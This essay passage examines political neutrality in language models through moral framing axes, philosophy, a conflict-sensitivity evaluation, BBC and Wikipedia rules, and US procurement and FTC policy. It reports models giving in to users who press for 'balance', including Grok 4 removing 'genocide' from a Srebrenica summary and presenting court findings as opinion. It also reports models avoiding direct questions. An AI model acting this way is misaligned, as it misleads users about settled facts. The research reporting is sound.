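Neutrality can also help whoever committed the graver wrong, and that may be the weaker side. A militia that massacres villagers benefits from being described as one of two parties to a dispute. A model that compensated for differences in power would move towards the oppression axis, while one that compensated for atrocities would often move towards the order axis. The advice to stop being neutral is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these matters more, and that is much of what the camps disagree about.

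One reply is that neutrality of aim differs from neutrality of effect. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1993 that a state should not set out to favour one comprehensive view of how to live, but he thought it impracticable for its actions to affect all such views equally. A model could likewise apply the same procedure to every conflict, even though its answers would help some parties more than others. Fisher and colleagues object that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. This is less of a problem with a model, because researchers can swap the parties in a prompt to check whether it still applies the same standard.

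Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. The middle column of the table applies their techniques to the axes.

| Technique | What it would mean for the axes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model won't describe the dispute | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without moral language | The chosen facts can still imply a judgement |
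| Reasonable pluralism | One answer covers every reasonable axis | Answers get long, and weak arguments may look credible |
| Output transparency | An answer uses one axis and admits it | The frame may influence readers anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same treatment of a dispute | Users can't get an answer suited to them |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets their own preferred axis | Users' existing biases may harden |
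| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's default | The default remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different models use different axes | Users have to compare models |

Reasonable pluralism is the closest to what most people would call a balanced answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), which discusses how to make models serve people whose values conflict, distinguishes it from two alternatives. One is a model that users can steer towards a chosen perspective. The other is a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's views. If half of a population would describe a war on the oppression axis, this second kind of model would use that axis in half of its answers. Its answers would be representative overall, but a user who asked once might see only one frame.

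Deciding what counts as "reasonable" is difficult. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements from the UN's declaration of human rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o labelled all the responses, including its own. The result still shows that a model can balance viewpoints even on questions where the researchers saw no need for it. They acknowledge that their choice of ideal answers was subjective, and a government that rejects some of those rights would have chosen differently.

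### When balance makes a conflict worse

Aid organizations have a practical reason to distrust balance. In the 1990s, researchers documented how well-meant aid had worsened the conflicts it was supposed to relieve. Many agencies now follow a principle called conflict sensitivity. Before acting in a fragile society, they ask whether the action would deepen divisions between groups or weaken the ties that connect them. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) applied this principle to nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

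Claude Opus 4 generated 15 basic scenarios from real conflicts, and a peacebuilding practitioner checked that they were realistic. Kryshtal then varied each scenario in five ways, making 90 three-turn conversations per model. One variation had the user press for "balance". The others changed the user's profession, the region or the period, or introduced coded language and ethnic slurs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for insensitivity, with 7 or more counting as a failure.

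| Failure rate | All conversations | Basic scenarios | User presses for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 13% | 100% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 20% | 87% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest overall failure rate, 6%. Five of the nine configurations failed at least 80% of the time when the user pressed for balance. Each variation had 15 conversations, so 87% means 13 failures. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the increase under pressure is far too large to dismiss.

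In one conversation, a user preparing a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre said that Serbian partners wanted the word "genocide" out of the title. Grok 4 replaced "genocide" with "events" and presented the legal classification as one interpretation among several, although two international courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide. Grok followed a version of the attribution rule, but it treated a court finding as an opinion.

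Kryshtal argues that Anthropic's even-handedness test suits ordinary politics but not cases like these, where courts or overwhelming evidence have established who is responsible. He also warns that when journalists, aid workers and governments all rely on the same models, they will repeat the same distortions. The Srebrenica example supports his argument well, but the full set of scenarios supports it less clearly, because responsibility is not equally settled in all of them. The models' average scores were worst on Israel-Palestine and Russia-Ukraine, both still fiercely disputed.

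The scoring standard is also not neutral among the axes. People of any politics could accept some of its criteria, such as those against denying atrocities or reducing a war to "ancient hatreds", but others are close to the oppression axis. These penalize models for treating parties as equivalent without recognizing "structural power asymmetries" and for using neutral language that hides structural violence. A model that described a war mainly as a collapse of public order could lose points for neglecting power, while no criterion specifically penalizes neglecting order. A low failure rate might therefore partly reflect a willingness to use the oppression axis.

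Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Five runs of the judge agreed closely (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the judge could have made the same mistake in every run. All the conversations were in English. The most dramatic failures came when users pushed for balance, so they show how easily models give in to pressure but provide little evidence about which frames models use unprompted.

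### Separating facts from judgements

Much of the disagreement disappears if a model can be neutral among the axes without being neutral about facts. A model can state that Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, and that international courts ruled it genocide, without using any axis. It uses an axis when it interprets the massacre as the persecution of a people, a collapse of civilized restraint or an example of the danger of unchecked state power. A neutral model could report all three readings without treating the perpetrators and victims alike.

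The separation of fact from judgement isn't perfect, because choosing which facts to report is also a judgement. Long-established institutions have had to work out rules for difficult cases, and one of the best known is whether to use the word "terrorist".

The BBC's editorial guidance advises journalists to attribute the word "terrorist" rather than use it in their own voice, and to prefer words that describe what someone did, such as "bomber", "gunman" or "kidnapper". After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, British ministers criticized the BBC for following this guidance. John Simpson, its world affairs editor, answered that it was not the BBC's job to tell people whom to support and whom to condemn. Later that month the BBC stopped using "militants" as its default description of Hamas, and more often noted that the British government and others had proscribed the group as a terrorist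 organization. With the revised wording, readers learn how governments classify Hamas and can make the moral judgement themselves.

A model could easily follow the BBC's rule, but it could also easily apply it unevenly. "Terrorist" usually belongs to the order axis. If a chatbot always attributed that word to a source but called one party "colonizers" in its own voice, its answers would tilt towards the oppression axis while appearing careful. To avoid this, it would need to treat loaded words from all three axes the same way.

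Wikipedia's policy on a neutral point of view is closer to the best-fit rule. Editors must represent the significant views in reliable sources roughly in proportion to their prominence there, and the policy warns against giving a fringe view equal standing. Editors should attribute opinions but avoid presenting established facts as opinions, a mistake Grok made with Srebrenica. This policy addresses false balance better than the BBC's rule on one word. Its weakness is that if most of the reliable sources on a war use the oppression axis, a faithful article will use it too.

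The BBC and Wikipedia also have safeguards that a chatbot lacks. Thousands of people can hear the same BBC broadcast and complain about it, and Wikipedia's editors argue in public over individual words. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so an unfair description may never be seen by anyone who would object to it.

### What the US government asks for

The US government now requires neutrality from the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order by President Trump, sets two conditions. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means they don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and their developers don't intentionally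 build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

This definition is not neutral among the axes either. The only dogma Trump's order names is DEI, under which it lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, all concepts that progressives use to describe oppression. It names no dogma from the liberty or order axes, so a model could avoid everything on the list and still describe every protest as a threat to civilization. The general ban on partisan judgements might cover that framing, but only if the developer had built it in on purpose. A default that a model picked up from its training text seems to fall outside Trump's order.

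The two conditions could also conflict. If Kling is right about the civil rights movement, an accurate history of segregation has to use the oppression axis heavily, and an official looking for signs of DEI might object to it.

In its December memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must request basic documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and must give their own staff a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies that want more evidence may ask for the vendor's bias tests, and OMB gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. A model can do well on such prompts while using only one axis. Hickok (2026) also criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves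 and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The order was still in effect in late 2026, but agencies have applied it differently. A Pentagon memo of October 20 called compliance mandatory and supplied sample contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, softened its approach after companies objected to its drafts. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency's new clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual and objective, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Of all these standards, "unsolicited ideological content"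 comes closest to describing a default axis, since it refers to ideology nobody asked for, but how much it covers will depend on how officials test for it. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

These rules apply to government purchases, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a policy that would affect chatbots the public uses. A company might be deceiving consumers if it steered answers towards undisclosed ideological goals, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The FTC aimed the proposal partly at state laws such as Colorado's, which it says force companies to alter their models' answers for ideological reasons. A company could avoid the charge by telling users clearly and repeatedly what its model puts ahead of accuracy, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive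 steering of AI products and services*. Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Their objection is stronger for moral frames than for facts, because an official can check a death toll against records, but deciding that an answer contains too much about oppression requires deciding how much oppression there was.

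### Should users choose the frame?

A developer could avoid some of these arguments by letting each user pick an axis. This would respect people's right to make up their own minds, and it fits Trump's executive order, which permits judgements that the user requests. It would also help users who want to understand an opponent, since a progressive could ask for the order reading of a riot as easily as the oppression reading.

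If users can choose the moral frame, most may choose the one they already hold. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, and they warn that a personalized model may reduce exposure to other views. Such a model would make it easy to engage in what Kling calls fast political thinking. Letting users choose also might not work reliably if a model's default frame persists when they ask for a different one.

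Letting users choose a moral frame doesn't remove the need for a default. Many people will never open the settings, and someone who has never heard of moral frames can't choose between them. A newspaper or ministry that publishes a model's summary also chooses for all its readers. Competition between models with different outlooks could help, but only if the models differ and users know how they differ. Fisher and colleagues say neither condition is met yet, and propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings for each country and language.

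A public default and user choice can work together. By default, a model could state established facts in its own voice, attribute contested moral claims, and give each axis space according to how much it helps to explain the dispute. If the evidence clearly favoured one reading, the model would say so and explain why. A user could ask for an account based on any single axis, but the facts would stay the same. Someone who asked for an account of the 2020 unrest in American cities purely as a breakdown of order would get one, with a one-sentence note that it leaves out why people were protesting.
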